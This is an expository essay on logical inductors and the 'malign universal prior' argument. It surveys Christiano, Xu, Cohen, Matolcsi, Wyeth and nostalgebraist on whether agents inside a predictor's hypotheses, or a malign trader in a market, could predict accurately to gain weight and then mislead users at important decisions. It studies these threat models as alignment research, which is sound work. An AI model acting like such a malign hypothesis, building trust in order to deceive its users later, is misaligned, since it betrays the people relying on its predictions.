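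The qualification covers cases where many sentences are true or false together. Suppose sentences come in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit of pi decides whether each batch is all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for every sentence. But each new batch makes up just over 90% of the sentences so far, so whenever a batch ends, the fraction that are true is above 90% or below 10%.

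Logical inductors can predict data as well as mathematics. To do so, we add symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on to the language, with b_i standing for "the ith bit is a 1", and no axioms about them. P_∞ then gives a probability to every finite string of bits x. There is a constant C > 0 such that

P_∞(x) ≥ C·M(x), for every string x,

where M is the Solomonoff prior, or universal semimeasure. The limiting prices dominate M, so their log loss on any sequence is at most −log C more than that of M. M does not dominate P_∞ in return. For instance, P_∞ gives positive probability to the bits forming a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, and M does not.

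Putnam's proof still applies here. Each day's prices are computable, but their limits are only limit-computable, like the predictions of M. In a shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that logical inductors do universal induction "given enough time to think".

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) reaches a similar limit by a different argument. It studies fixed probability assignments over a language that includes arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, a formula of arithmetic that defined the assignment would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. So no such formula exists, and no program can compute the assignment. If the requirement covers provable statements instead of true ones, a formula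 can define the assignment, but still no program can compute it.

The limiting prices of a logical inductor also depend on what the axioms can prove. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" converges to $1. But the axioms cannot prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent in general, so the limiting price of that claim is below $1.

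### Differences from the ideal reasoner

The most important difference is that no trader needs a complete model of the world, whereas each hypothesis in Solomonoff induction has to predict the whole sequence of data. A trader can profit from a difference between the prices of φ and "not not φ" without any information about what φ means. The market combines many such corrections, so the theorems do not assume that the truth is among a list of hypotheses. Logical inductors also learn accurate probabilities for claims about their own prices, while the ideal reasoner cannot include itself among its hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) instead approaches self-reference with an imaginary oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

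The limit on a trader's running time is loose. The time an efficient trader takes each day can grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of days, but that polynomial can include any constant, so the trader may take 10^100 steps on a single day. It can also bet on sentences about computations far too long for it to run.

What counts as simple still depends on an arbitrary choice. The algorithm gives more weight to traders near the start of its list, but the list can be in any computable order. In the limit, every sentence φ that the axioms do not refute has a probability of at least C·2^(−K(φ)) for some constant C > 0, and C may differ between logical inductors.

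Logical inductors also need not be Cartesian, because they can assign probabilities directly to statements about programs, numbers or the world, as well as to statements about their own inputs. But a trader that bets on a camera's readings by simulating physics still has to find the camera in the simulation.

### How long learning takes

Every theorem above describes the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. For example, we could set every price to 0 on each of the first million days. The criterion therefore gives no assurance about the prices on the particular day someone uses the system.

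For the paper's specific algorithm, the proof implies a finite but weak bound on a trader's winnings. The supertrader gains at most $1 in total and loses at most $2 on all the other traders, so the copy of trader k with budget b can win at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 20 with a $1 budget, that is about $6.3 million. If the trader makes at most $1 from each mistake, the bound allows more than six million mistakes of a kind the trader can detect. By comparison, a Bayesian mixture that gave a hypothesis the same weight, 2^(−21), would have a regret of at most 21 bits relative to that hypothesis.

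No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose one could give, for any sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below $1, so for some ε the price will be below 1 − ε on some day after the deadline. But no program can decide, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it is a theorem.

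The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds prices by brute-force search. If the supertrader traded 100 sentences and the search tried prices in whole cents, there would be about 10^200 combinations of prices. The search might have to check each one against about 10^30 ways of assigning true or false to the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They hope the theory will provide ideas for practical methods and a standard for comparing them, as Solomonoff induction has done for prediction.

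Logical induction might be useful in the theory of agents that can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses an agent called FairBot, which decides whether to cooperate by searching for a proof about the other agent. If a limited search fails to find the proof, logical induction could give FairBot a probability instead. But the algorithm cannot direct its effort towards the particular claim an agent needs for a decision, so it might not give a useful probability in time.

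### Whether a trader could be malign

A malign hypothesis contains an agent that predicts well so that it can mislead the user later. The counterpart in a logical inductor would be a trader that makes money from sound trades and later spends it to distort a price that matters to the user.

Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) gives a general argument for worrying about such hypotheses, though it concerns learned models, not markets. It argues that a rich set of hypotheses includes some malign ones, and that some of these will score very well, so a powerful search that keeps only the hypotheses with very good scores will keep them too. Demski adds that a prior can be nearly optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if an adversary chooses when they happen.

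Much of this applies to traders by analogy. The algorithm lets a trader risk its past winnings as well as its budget, so a successful trader gains influence over prices, as a successful hypothesis gains weight in a Bayesian mixture. Requiring traders to be efficient does not exclude agents. Demski points out that human thinking takes only linear time, since the same brain produces each output. A malign trader may have an easier task than a malign hypothesis, which must predict all of the data well. The trader could make money by betting on arithmetic, then use it to influence the price of a claim about the user.

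A market also has a defence that a Bayesian mixture lacks, because other traders can bet against a distorted price. If the distortions follow a pattern that an efficient trader can detect, that trader profits from them.

The criterion also limits how much a malign trader can lose by distorting prices. Suppose an efficient malign trader makes sound trades on most days and distorts prices on the others. A second trader could copy only the sound trades. If the second trader's possible losses are bounded, its winnings must be bounded too, or it would exploit the market. The malign trader's total losses from distorting prices therefore cannot exceed its budget plus the most the second trader can win.

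That may still be enough for one disastrous error. Suppose a false sentence is priced at 10 cents, and the other traders would sell a total of 50 shares if the price rose to 90 cents. A malign trader could hold the price at 90 cents for a day by buying those 50 shares for $45. It would lose the $45 when the prover settled the sentence, but if that took a year, the user might act on the price long before then.

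Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor. Their theorems do not show whether a trader could contain an agent with goals of its own, or whether such a trader would become rich enough to significantly influence the inductor's beliefs. Demski thinks the central difficulty with inner optimizers is that researchers lack an argument to rule them out, and the logical induction criterion does not supply one.

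## The argument that the universal prior is malign

The idea of a malign trader comes from an older argument about the Solomonoff prior. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if anyone used this prior to make an important decision, agents living inside the prior's programs would probably control most of the prediction. The argument concerns the ideal reasoner, and whether it also applies to predictors that a computer can run is a separate question.

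In Christiano's example, an AI predicts the readings of a camera, and its owners use the predictions to make decisions with large economic effects. They hope that most of the weight will go to the "intended program", which simulates the physics of our universe and reports what the camera records. Like any Cartesian hypothesis, this program needs extra bits to locate its source of data, including bits that specify when the camera starts recording and how its signal turns into 0s and 1s. A shorter program that produced the same data could outweigh it.

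Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses an invented programming language to show why the shortest program for a task may be a strange one. In this language, a character of code counts only if the programmer types it ten times in a row, but quoted text needs no repetition. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type out one command that runs quoted text as ordinary Python. Every program written this way has Python's security flaws, even if the new language has none of its own. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts the camera might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

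### The premises

The argument needs six premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent agents evolve and eventually control much of what happens.
2. Some of these agents discover that their physics is simple. They infer that programs containing them carry weight in the universal prior, so their actions can affect the predictions of anyone who uses it.
3. Some of them want to affect those predictions, because the users' decisions have consequences that they care about.
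4. They can find simple ways of reading bits from their universe, called output channels, and control what those channels contain.
5. They predict a user's data correctly for as long as it suits them, which preserves their program's weight, and then mislead the user at an important decision.
6. Their program, including the instructions for reading the channel, is shorter than the intended program or not much longer.

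If all six hold, malign hypotheses will have much of the weight when the user makes the decision.

Vlad Mikulik restated the argument in 2018 using one premise, that for some strings, specifying a machine that contains a reasoner who decides to output the string takes fewer bits than specifying the string's intended source. If the gap is more than a few bits, the reasoner's machine supplies most of the string's prior probability, because the prior gives more weight to shorter programs. The dispute is therefore about the premise. Mikulik treats Christiano's story as one way to show that such strings exist, and finds it plausible that some do, but doubts that agents dominate the prior as a whole.

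The universal prior does not penalize running time, so the agents can spend billions of years learning their own physics and simulating other civilizations before their program prints its first bit.

Unlikely choices by the agents also take few bits to specify. If only one civilization in 1,000 tries to influence the prior, the malign hypothesis loses a factor of 1,000 in weight, or about 10 bits. In an example from Christiano, malign programs start with 1,000 times the weight of the intended program, or 99.9% of the total. If the agents then decided by a coin flip whether to act, the malign programs' share would fall only to 99.8%. An objection that reduces their weight by a few bits therefore matters only if the malign and intended programs have similar weights.

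### The anthropic update

The agents cannot predict everyone's data at once. If their program has weight w and they choose at random among N users, the hypothesis that they are predicting any particular user has weight w/N. They can raise this weight by ignoring users whose decisions don't matter to them. They can also ignore users whose universal machine makes the agents' universe hard to describe, since the agents' program would have little weight on such a machine. This narrowing is called the anthropic update.

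*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) discusses the passage where Christiano proposes this strategy, and objects that agents inside a computable universe cannot compute the universal prior they are supposed to be looking for. This objection concerns limited computation.

Jessica Taylor (2017) explains in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that Solomonoff induction cannot make the anthropic update itself. It weights programs by length alone, without adjusting for the fact that someone is using it on a particular machine to make a decision. The intended program therefore has to pick out the camera from everything else in the universe, while the agents consider only the kinds of data that someone might feed to a predictor.

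A commenter on Mikulik's restatement objected that a program containing agents who want to mislead us about one particular string would need all the information in that string, plus the information that specifies the agents. Christiano replied that the program does not have to specify the string, because the agents can choose at random among all the strings worth influencing. If one string in a quadrillion is worth influencing, this saves about 50 bits.

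### Xu's estimates in bits

Xu tries to quantify both sides, using Conway's Game of Life as the agents' universe. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers have written its rules in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu takes the lowest figure because agents can concentrate on users whose machines favour them. A friend of Xu's thinks those 6 bytes contain only about 4 bytes of information.

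| Quantity | Xu's figure | In bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | about 4 bytes | 32 | A real program, with its information content estimated |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 | Guess that an 8-by-8 square is enough |
| Which cell to read, and when | 2 bytes | 16 | Guess |
| Any universe with agents, including its channel | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 | Guess based on the figures above |
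| Information in the user's data | at least 1 megabyte | at least 8 million | Guess |
| Saving from targeting users of a favourable machine | factor of a million to a billion | 20 to 30 | Guess |
| Saving from targeting important decisions | factor of 1,000 | 10 | Guess that Xu calls conservative |

The starting pattern is the least certain part of the Game of Life example. Xu's evidence is that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever and that, in a related game, a 12-cell pattern can copy itself. Neither is close to intelligent life, and nobody has shown that any 8-by-8 pattern leads to it.

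The two savings total 30 to 40 bits. They raise the agents' prior probability by a factor of a billion to a trillion, but amount to only 4 or 5 bytes of program length. If the agents' universe took 1,000 bytes to specify instead of 10, specifying it would take 7,920 more bits, about 200 times a 40-bit saving. The savings can decide which program gets more weight when the two are otherwise close in length, but most of the uncertainty is in the length of the agents' program and in the number of bits needed to locate the camera, which Xu does not estimate separately.

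The megabyte in Xu's argument is the information needed to establish that someone is using the Solomonoff prior, on a particular machine, for an important decision. Any program that fits so much data must be about a million bytes long, which leaves plenty of room to specify a universe in 1,000 bytes and add details that make its inhabitants care about this decision. But the intended program has the same room, so this shows only that a malign hypothesis could fit within that length, not that it would be shorter than the intended program.

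As a defence, Xu also suggests letting very precise historical data determine which universal machine the predictor uses. Agents without enough computing power to simulate that history would not know which users to target, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits. Agents in a universe with far more computing power than ours might still be able to simulate it, and agents in different universes might coordinate to spread their influence.

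### Whether the agents could control an output channel

The agents may be unable to control the simplest channels. In the Game of Life, specifying "read this cell from the first step onwards" takes few bits, but no agents exist at the first step. By the time they evolve, the channel has already printed a long string they could not control, which almost certainly does not match the user's data. Xu gives Christiano's reply that the intended program has the same problem. The camera did not exist at the start of our universe either, so that program must also specify a late starting time and an awkward place to read from. Some very large numbers have short descriptions, so specifying a late start need not take many bits.

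A channel might also run too fast. If a program reads a cell at every step, nobody in the Game of Life could simulate Earth quickly enough to keep up, but the agents could run the simulation beforehand and then broadcast the results. If their physics does not let them change a cell at every step, they could use the simplest channel they can control.

Michael Cohen, another alignment researcher, made a more basic objection. A simulated universe exists on the machine's work tapes, and nothing on those tapes depends on the output tape, so the agents can study their physics forever without learning how their program turns events into output. Cohen considered a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, all in binary. In each of its 80 possible situations, it can be instructed to print a 0, print a 1 or print nothing. That gives 3^80 possible sets of output instructions,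 or about 127 bits of uncertainty, even for agents who know everything else about the machine. For every set that prints a 1 when the agents light a beacon, an equally likely set prints a 0.

Christiano replied that swapping 0s and 1s halves the agents' chance of success but also halves the weight of the intended program. The agents only need the channels they can control to have more total weight than the instructions that happen to read a particular camera, so they don't have to know which channel is the right one. They can use many channels at once, for instance by running extreme high-energy experiments, arranging matter in star-sized patterns or building a quadrillion cameras. The builders of the original camera did not try to make it easy for a program to find.

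Cohen doubted that sensible agents would do this. He argued that if they think their universe is running because its output has matched someone's data so far, their safest policy is to change nothing. Christiano, however, was describing programs that have not yet started to produce output, just as the intended program outputs nothing until someone builds the camera.

Christiano's reply seems to show that ignorance of the output tape does not make control impossible, but it does not establish how large the agents' advantage is. Christiano acknowledged that the camera has some advantages too, because it exists earlier in history and in a world with fewer interesting things to read from, but he judged them small without calculating them.

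### Whether they would try, and whether they would cancel out

The prior does not penalize computation, but the agents would have to use their own resources to simulate many other universes in enough detail to find important decisions. They could instead use those resources for things they value in their own universe. Xu answers that most of this work needs to be done only once and can then be used for many targets. The agents would need more resources if success depended on reproducing the exact history of each target.

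Agents in different universes will also want different things, so their efforts might cancel out, and if they expected this, they might not try. But the simplest universe of agents may outweigh the rest combined, since a program 10 bits shorter than the next shortest has about 1,000 times the weight. Different agents may also care about different decisions. Even if 100 equally simple universes competed over the same decision, each could act with a probability of 1%. Each would lose about 7 bits but still get a hundredth of the benefit on average.

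Another objection is that misleading the user must make a program longer. A program that predicts correctly for N bits and then switches needs extra bits to specify the switch, as the patched programs in the worked example did, so the version without the switch should get more weight. Xu replies that a malign program contains only the physics, the starting pattern and the channel. The agents that evolve in that universe work out for themselves that they should predict well and mislead later, so the program doesn't have to specify the switch.

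This reply is correct about the text of the program. The malign hypothesis still loses probability because agents might not evolve, might not choose this strategy, or might not aim it at this user, but how much it loses depends on how agents behave. If most advanced civilizations would adopt the strategy, the hypothesis loses almost no probability.

### A harmless program with the same advantage

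Cohen also argued that a program could make the anthropic update without any agents. It would contain an instruction such as "take the universal prior, and keep only strings that matter to someone making an important decision". It would gain the same advantage as the agents without misleading anyone. If it were shorter than the malign programs, it would outweigh them.

Christiano had anticipated this in the original post. The instruction requires a description of the universal prior in that prior's own language, and even a simple language's interpreter, written in that language, tends to be much longer than a program for a simple universe. The agents discover the prior by reasoning, so their program does not have to describe it. Cohen thought this saving was illusory because a universe that produces advanced agents must also support general computation. Universes that produce the right computation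 should therefore be about as common as those that produce the right agents.

Cohen later gave rough estimates for each step. The malign route needed 18 bits for agents to emerge, 18 for the program not to have printed anything yet, 40 for the agents to guess a channel correctly, 15 for them to decide to predict important strings and 5 for them to decide to mislead. The total is 96 bits, compared with 30 for the direct program, which gives the direct program about 10^20 times the weight of the malign one. But Cohen's ranges were wide, at 18 to 150 bits for the channel and 18 to 100 for the direct program.

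The last two steps of this calculation together assume that only about one civilization in a million would try to mislead users. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Christiano also proposed a different malign program, which searches many universes for patterns that look like deliberate messages and prints what they contain. It seemed to Christiano that for any search that finds important predictions, there must be a simpler search that finds something agents could write. Cohen accepted that the simpler search would save a significant number of bits, and thought that the two kinds of search probably differed in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

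Those concessions bring the malign route and the harmless program close in length. Suppose that searching for messages takes 18 bits and searching for important predictions takes 30. If the agents' decisions still add 20 bits, the malign route takes 38 and the harmless program has 256 times its weight. But a search for deliberate messages finds only civilizations that have already decided to send them, so Christiano thought that most of the 15 bits counted for that decision should be dropped. If all 15 are dropped, the malign route takes 23 bits and has 128 times the weight of the harmless program. Neither side had a way to measure these quantities, and a few bits either way change the answer.

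### Matolcsi's version without Solomonoff induction

David Matolcsi (2024) suggests in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the dispute over bits may be a distraction. Matolcsi imagines that humanity builds a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest best prediction. During a territorial dispute with aliens, people ask the Oracle how likely the president is to approve of their choice ten years later if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

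On ordinary evidence, humanity would win the war and the president would be glad. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle during such a crisis takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated crises for each real one. It also reasons that the most likely purpose of these simulations is to influence real Oracles. The simulators would therefore show the Oracle an approving president if it recommended what they wanted, and a disappointed one if it didn't. The Oracle estimates what typical simulators value, concludes that they have more in common with the aliens than with humans, and predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

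Matolcsi finds two mistakes in the way people used the Oracle. One is overlooking that the Oracle and the humans may disagree about whether they are in a simulation. A farmer in the disputed territory can reason that nobody would simulate a farmer's whole life just to fool an Oracle, but the Oracle can reason that the farmer may not exist outside the one sentence it has heard.

The more serious mistake is to ask the Oracle for probabilities when the stakes differ. Suppose there are a million simulated crises for each real one, but the real decision has a trillion times the impact of a simulated one. The Oracle gives the real case a probability of about one in a million. Weighted by its consequences, the real case matters a million times more than all the simulated cases together. Anyone who wants to do good should therefore act as if the crisis is real, even if they believe it probably isn't.

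In 2017, Taylor considered a similar remedy, in which the predictor knows that it is part of the world, so locating itself adds no complexity to its hypotheses. Taylor was pessimistic about it, because aliens could then build many copies of the predictor and feed them misleading data. The copies would not have to be simulations, since the aliens could set up real planets as "zoos" and control events there with hidden nanobots. Giving more weight to predictors with more influence over the universe would help, but someone would have to know which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything about it. If the weighting were wrong, the aliens could exploit it by giving their zoos control of regions that only seemed to matter.

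The Solomonoff prior comes back into Matolcsi's version if the universe is infinite. There are then infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so comparing their numbers requires a rule for weighting them. One such rule, which Matolcsi takes to be the Solomonoff prior, gives less weight to universes, and to moments within them, that take longer to describe. Simulators then no longer need to run many simulations, because a single one in a place that is easy to describe could have a high weight.

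Matolcsi's version doesn't require agents to guess an output channel, and it makes the danger easier to see. But it does require a predictor that gives weight to simulation arguments and can estimate what the simulators want. A commenter on a later post argued that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any observation, so the predictor can't use it to infer anything about the simulators' values. The reply was that simulators might still share some values, which would push predictions in one direction. Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in the real world in the intermediate term, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

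### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who studies the theory of AIXI, used to reject Christiano's argument. He argued that if the universal prior is the right way to reason, and it gives a high probability to being in a manipulated simulation, then we should believe that too, and it doesn't count as an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes giving up this view after conversations with other researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat. We know that anything making predictions about our universe must be part of it, running on a brain or a computer, but Solomonoff induction does not assume this. Before seeing any data, it treats the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as a possible source of its inputs, and it needs extra bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. Wyeth concludes that this apparent mistake could give the agents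 in Christiano's argument a way to manipulate its predictions.

Wyeth and Hutter analyse a variant of AIXI that treats the agent's actions and observations as a single string drawn from the universal distribution. The agent then has to predict its own behaviour, but its hypotheses are still Cartesian.

In a review published with Xu's article, Vanessa Kosoy also attributes the problem to these Cartesian hypotheses. Kosoy argues that any predictor is at risk if it favours simple explanations, has Cartesian hypotheses and is intelligent enough to work out which civilizations are likely to exist. Kosoy thinks removing the instructions for locating the observer would remove the malign hypotheses' astronomical advantage, but not the hypotheses themselves. Christiano agrees that this would remove one advantage, but expects the agents to still benefit from targeting important decisions.

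Wyeth calls the universe where someone is using the prior Predictoria and the universe of the would-be manipulators Adversaria. A comparison by Wei Dai, which Wyeth quotes, assumes that both have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions, and that Adversaria builds copies of Predictoria. The shortest programs then have these lengths:

real Predictoria: K(physics) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions) + K(location of the predictor)

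copy in Adversaria: K(physics) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(location of the copy)

The complexity of the physics cancels out. If the starting conditions are about equally complex, and a copy is no harder to locate than the original, each copy has about as much weight as the real Predictoria. Dai concludes that if Adversaria runs a trillion copies, together they will far outweigh the original.

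Wyeth disputes the last step in the comments on the post. Whether the step holds depends on how a program finds a planet. Suppose the instruction "find the planet where someone built this predictor" takes 50 bits when there is only one such planet. With a trillion copies, the program needs about 40 more bits to specify which one. Each copy then has a trillionth of the weight the planet would have if it were the only one, so the copies together have the same weight as that one planet. But if the program can only locate a planet by its coordinates, every planet takes about the same number of bits to specify, and a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight of one. The number of simulations therefore matters much less if programs can search for predictors by description.

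Wyeth adds that a complete malign hypothesis must also specify when Adversaria intervenes. Few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 programs are shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than 1,024 moments can have a complexity below 10 bits, however long history lasts. Moments with short descriptions must therefore become rarer as time passes. Each time one goes by without an intervention, the malign hypotheses lose weight, so Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene. Dai answers that Adversaria can stop a simulation after intervening and start another from an untouched record, so some simulations always match Predictoria's history so far. Wyeth thinks Predictoria would eventually learn that nobody will intervene, but that fear of Adversaria might affect decisions for many years first.

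John Wentworth makes a related point in another review of Xu's article. Because Solomonoff induction converges in any computable world, agents who keep making false predictions must eventually lose their influence. This guarantee fails if the world depends on the predictions, as it does when people act on them. Christiano answers that the agents could also wait for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. The regret bound allows a late error of this kind.

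Wyeth's remaining comparison is between the bits needed to describe Adversaria and the bits needed to locate the predictor in Predictoria. Adversaria's inhabitants are interested only in decision-makers, which supplies most of the location without extra bits. But the honest program cannot be at much of a disadvantage. If Adversaria's physics reliably leads to intelligent life, then describing that physics also gives a short description of intelligence, which the honest program could use to search Predictoria for a predictor. This resembles Cohen's argument for a harmless program. Wyeth concludes that Adversaria has no drastic advantage at the start and that its position worsens over time.

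Adversaria also has to meet a long list of conditions:

- Its physics must be simple.
- It must produce intelligent life by itself, because a program that spelled out what intelligence is could use that description to find the predictor directly.
- This probably has to happen fairly early, since late times may take many bits to specify.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible universes.
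- They must have enough computing power to simulate those universes.
- They may have to coordinate with other would-be manipulators, although none of them can compute the universal prior.

Predictoria, for its part, must be computable and preferably simple, and must be able to reason about Adversaria.

These conditions may not defeat the argument if they only reduce the number of suitable universes. If 1% of simple universes with agents met them all, the malign hypotheses would lose about 7 bits, much less than Xu's savings of 30 to 40 bits. If each of the six conditions on Adversaria excluded 99% of the remaining universes, the loss would be about 40 bits, enough to cancel the savings. A condition that no civilization met would defeat the argument. The fourth is the most likely to be such a condition, because Wyeth suspects that caring about influence over other possible universes is a philosophical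 mistake, which advanced agents might all recognize.

Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and is unsure whether the question matters for alignment at all. Christiano also thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He thinks it starts when a predictor's hypotheses contain agents much more capable than the person using the predictor, and that we should avoid this situation for other reasons too.

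## Whether the malign prior argument survives limited computation

The agents in Christiano's argument live inside a computer program, so they can compute only what a program can, and the universal prior is not computable. In 2024 the writer nostalgebraist objected that the argument therefore fails. The agents are supposed to search other universes for people who use the universal prior and decide which predictions to feed them. If those people can compute the prior exactly, their universe is not computable and the agents cannot simulate it. If their universe is computable, they must be using a computable substitute, and we cannot infer the agents' weight in the substitute from their weight in the universal prior.

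According to nostalgebraist, that weight is probably tiny. A practical substitute has to produce answers in time, so it would exclude or penalize slow programs, as cut-off induction and speed priors do. The agents' program is very slow because it simulates a universe from its beginning until life evolves and beyond. The agents can therefore influence the universal prior, whose users they cannot predict, but not the users of a practical substitute, whom they can predict. If this is right, the argument fails at the premise that the agents can predict a user's data for as long as it suits them and then mislead the user.

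### Why the agents fall behind

Suppose the substitute did run the agents' program. Agents who tried to foresee its predictions by simulation would end up simulating themselves:

1. The outer program simulates the agents' universe, including galaxies that have nothing to do with the prediction.
2. A computer in that universe simulates the user's universe, which has irrelevant galaxies of its own.
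3. A computer in the user's universe runs the predictor, which divides its time among many programs.
4. One of those programs is the outer program, so the layers begin again.

Suppose one trip through these layers slows the computation by a factor of 1,000, which is probably far too low. After the outer program has run for 10^15 steps, the copy inside it has run for at most 10^12. If the predictor reads the agents' channel at step 10^15, the agents' simulation will not reach that reading until the outer program's step 10^18, long after their chance to write on the channel has passed.

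The agents could try to reason about the future instead of simulating it, and nostalgebraist grants that they might guess a channel the predictor has used once will be used again. But to decide what to write on it, they would have to forecast what happens in the user's world over an extremely long period.

One commenter thought such reasoning was ordinary. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how the officials will choose whom to trust, and can exploit this without building a copy of the government. Most problems can be solved by many algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency, so a program inside a predictor may be able to predict well with much less computation than the whole predictor uses. The commenter conceded that a predictor that wasted no computation would be safe, because no program inside it could do better with less computation.

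Cut-off induction certainly wastes computation. With the limits in the earlier example, 50 bits and a million steps, a single program inside it that predicted well would need about 10^15 times less computation than the whole procedure. But a million steps are too few to simulate a civilization. For Christiano's agents to appear, the user would have to raise the step limit until a single program could simulate a universe, and then run every other program for as long.

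### Regular and singular limits

This exchange led to a more general question, which is when an idealized model is a good guide to reality. Mathematicians often solve a simple problem first and then add a complication of some small size ε. In a regular problem, the solution for a tiny ε is the ideal solution plus a tiny correction. In a singular problem, the solution differs in kind however small ε is. Two equations show the difference:

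x² + εx − 1 = 0

εx² + x − 1 = 0

With ε = 0, the first equation has the solutions 1 and −1. With ε = 0.001, they move only slightly, to about 0.9995 and −1.0005. The second equation has only the solution 1 when ε = 0. With ε = 0.001 it has two, 0.999 and about −1,001, and the negative one moves further from zero as ε shrinks. Anyone who studied only the ideal case would never learn that this solution existed. As a physical example, nostalgebraist gives the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane wing, which takes up almost no space but has a large effect on the wing.

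In the ideal case for the malign prior, the agents can consult the universal prior exactly. The prior they consult is then the same one that contains them, so a single consistent solution settles every layer. If they can only approximate it, with error ε, the prior inside their simulation is coarser than the one outside, the next one in is coarser still, and each layer affects the one above. If every layer added an error of 1%, the total could reach 100% after about a hundred layers, or it might settle at some small value. We can't determine which from the ideal model, because it has no such series, and nostalgebraist therefore thinks the problem is singular. There is also no reason to expect ε to be small, since a single program would be approximating a sum over all programs.

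The commenter accepted this test and agreed that the malign prior argument fails if the problem is singular, but guessed that the problem is regular. In chess, a program's best move depends on what its opponent will do, which depends on what the opponent expects the program to do, and so on. Some chess programs handle this by treating both sides' moves as random beyond a certain depth, and they play well.

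Chess shows that reasoning about other reasoners can work with crude models of the deeper levels. But a chess program has the exact rules and can test its methods by playing games. The agents would never find out whether their approximation had worked, and a small error could make them predict the wrong data, which would eliminate their program before any important decision. The commenter also suggested starting from a computable prior over a finite set of programs that all halt, some of which contain clever agents. This removes the uncomputability but not the slowdown, because no program in the set has time to run the whole set.

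### Whether a message could get through

If the trouble comes from self-reference, one remedy is a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary machine that answers questions of the form "does program P print a 1 with probability above p?", where P may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

This freedom avoids the contradiction in Putnam's construction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself print a 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would print a 0, and if it always answered no, the program would print a 1, so either answer would be wrong. The only consistent solution is that the oracle answers yes half the time and the program prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Such oracles, like logical inductors,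 can be shown to exist using a fixed-point theorem.

The commenter who defended the malign prior argument took Christiano's work on developing reflective oracles as a sign that he had seen the problem of self-reference. Another commenter replied that consistency is not enough, because the agents also need to send a message. If they act against a prediction of their own behaviour, the only consistent prediction is random noise, as in the example above. If they act as the oracle predicts, many predictions are consistent, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one it gives. For example, a program that prints a 1 exactly when the oracle predicts it will could print a 1 always, never or half the time.

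The sceptic's opponent replied that noise is a special case. If the agents had 2^100 possible actions and only two were consistent with the oracle's predictions, the oracle would narrow down their behaviour by 99 bits. The sceptic answered that an oracle can be informative only about behaviour that does not depend on its answers, but withdrew this after the opponent pointed out that players in ordinary games respond to each other and still end up in predictable positions. Both agreed that settling the matter would take a formal model, which neither had. The sceptic had shown that a reflective oracle does not guarantee a message, but a message may still be possible. The 99-bit figure comes from an invented example that does not analyse agents who want to mislead a predictor.

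*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a later paper by a team at Google, uses reflective oracles to study agents that start from a Solomonoff prior and predict their own actions as well as their observations. These agents can form consistent predictions of each other at every level of "what I think you think I think". The paper also proposes the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to Solomonoff induction with reflective oracles. Wyeth places it about halfway between that approach and logical induction.

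This answers part of nostalgebraist's worry by showing that a world of predictors that predict each other can be coherent in the ideal case. It does not show what happens when each predictor has only an approximation. It also would not obviously make the prior safe. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano expected an identical problem if a reflective oracle replaced Solomonoff induction.

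### A penalty on running time as a remedy

Xu considers whether a speed prior would keep the agents out. Their program has to run while they take control of their universe, learn its physics and simulate other universes, and a speed prior penalizes all of this computation. But under the version that counts program length once, each doubling of the running time adds only one bit to the penalty, so a program that takes 10^30 times as many steps as another is penalized by only about 100 bits more.

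The intended program in Christiano's example is also slow, because it simulates our universe from the beginning. So the penalty depends on how much slower the malign program is, and the malign program could even be faster. Agents who understood our physics might find shortcuts, or simulate only the surroundings of one camera, while the intended program simulates every galaxy. In that case, the penalty would not change Xu's estimate that targeting saves the agents 30 to 40 bits.

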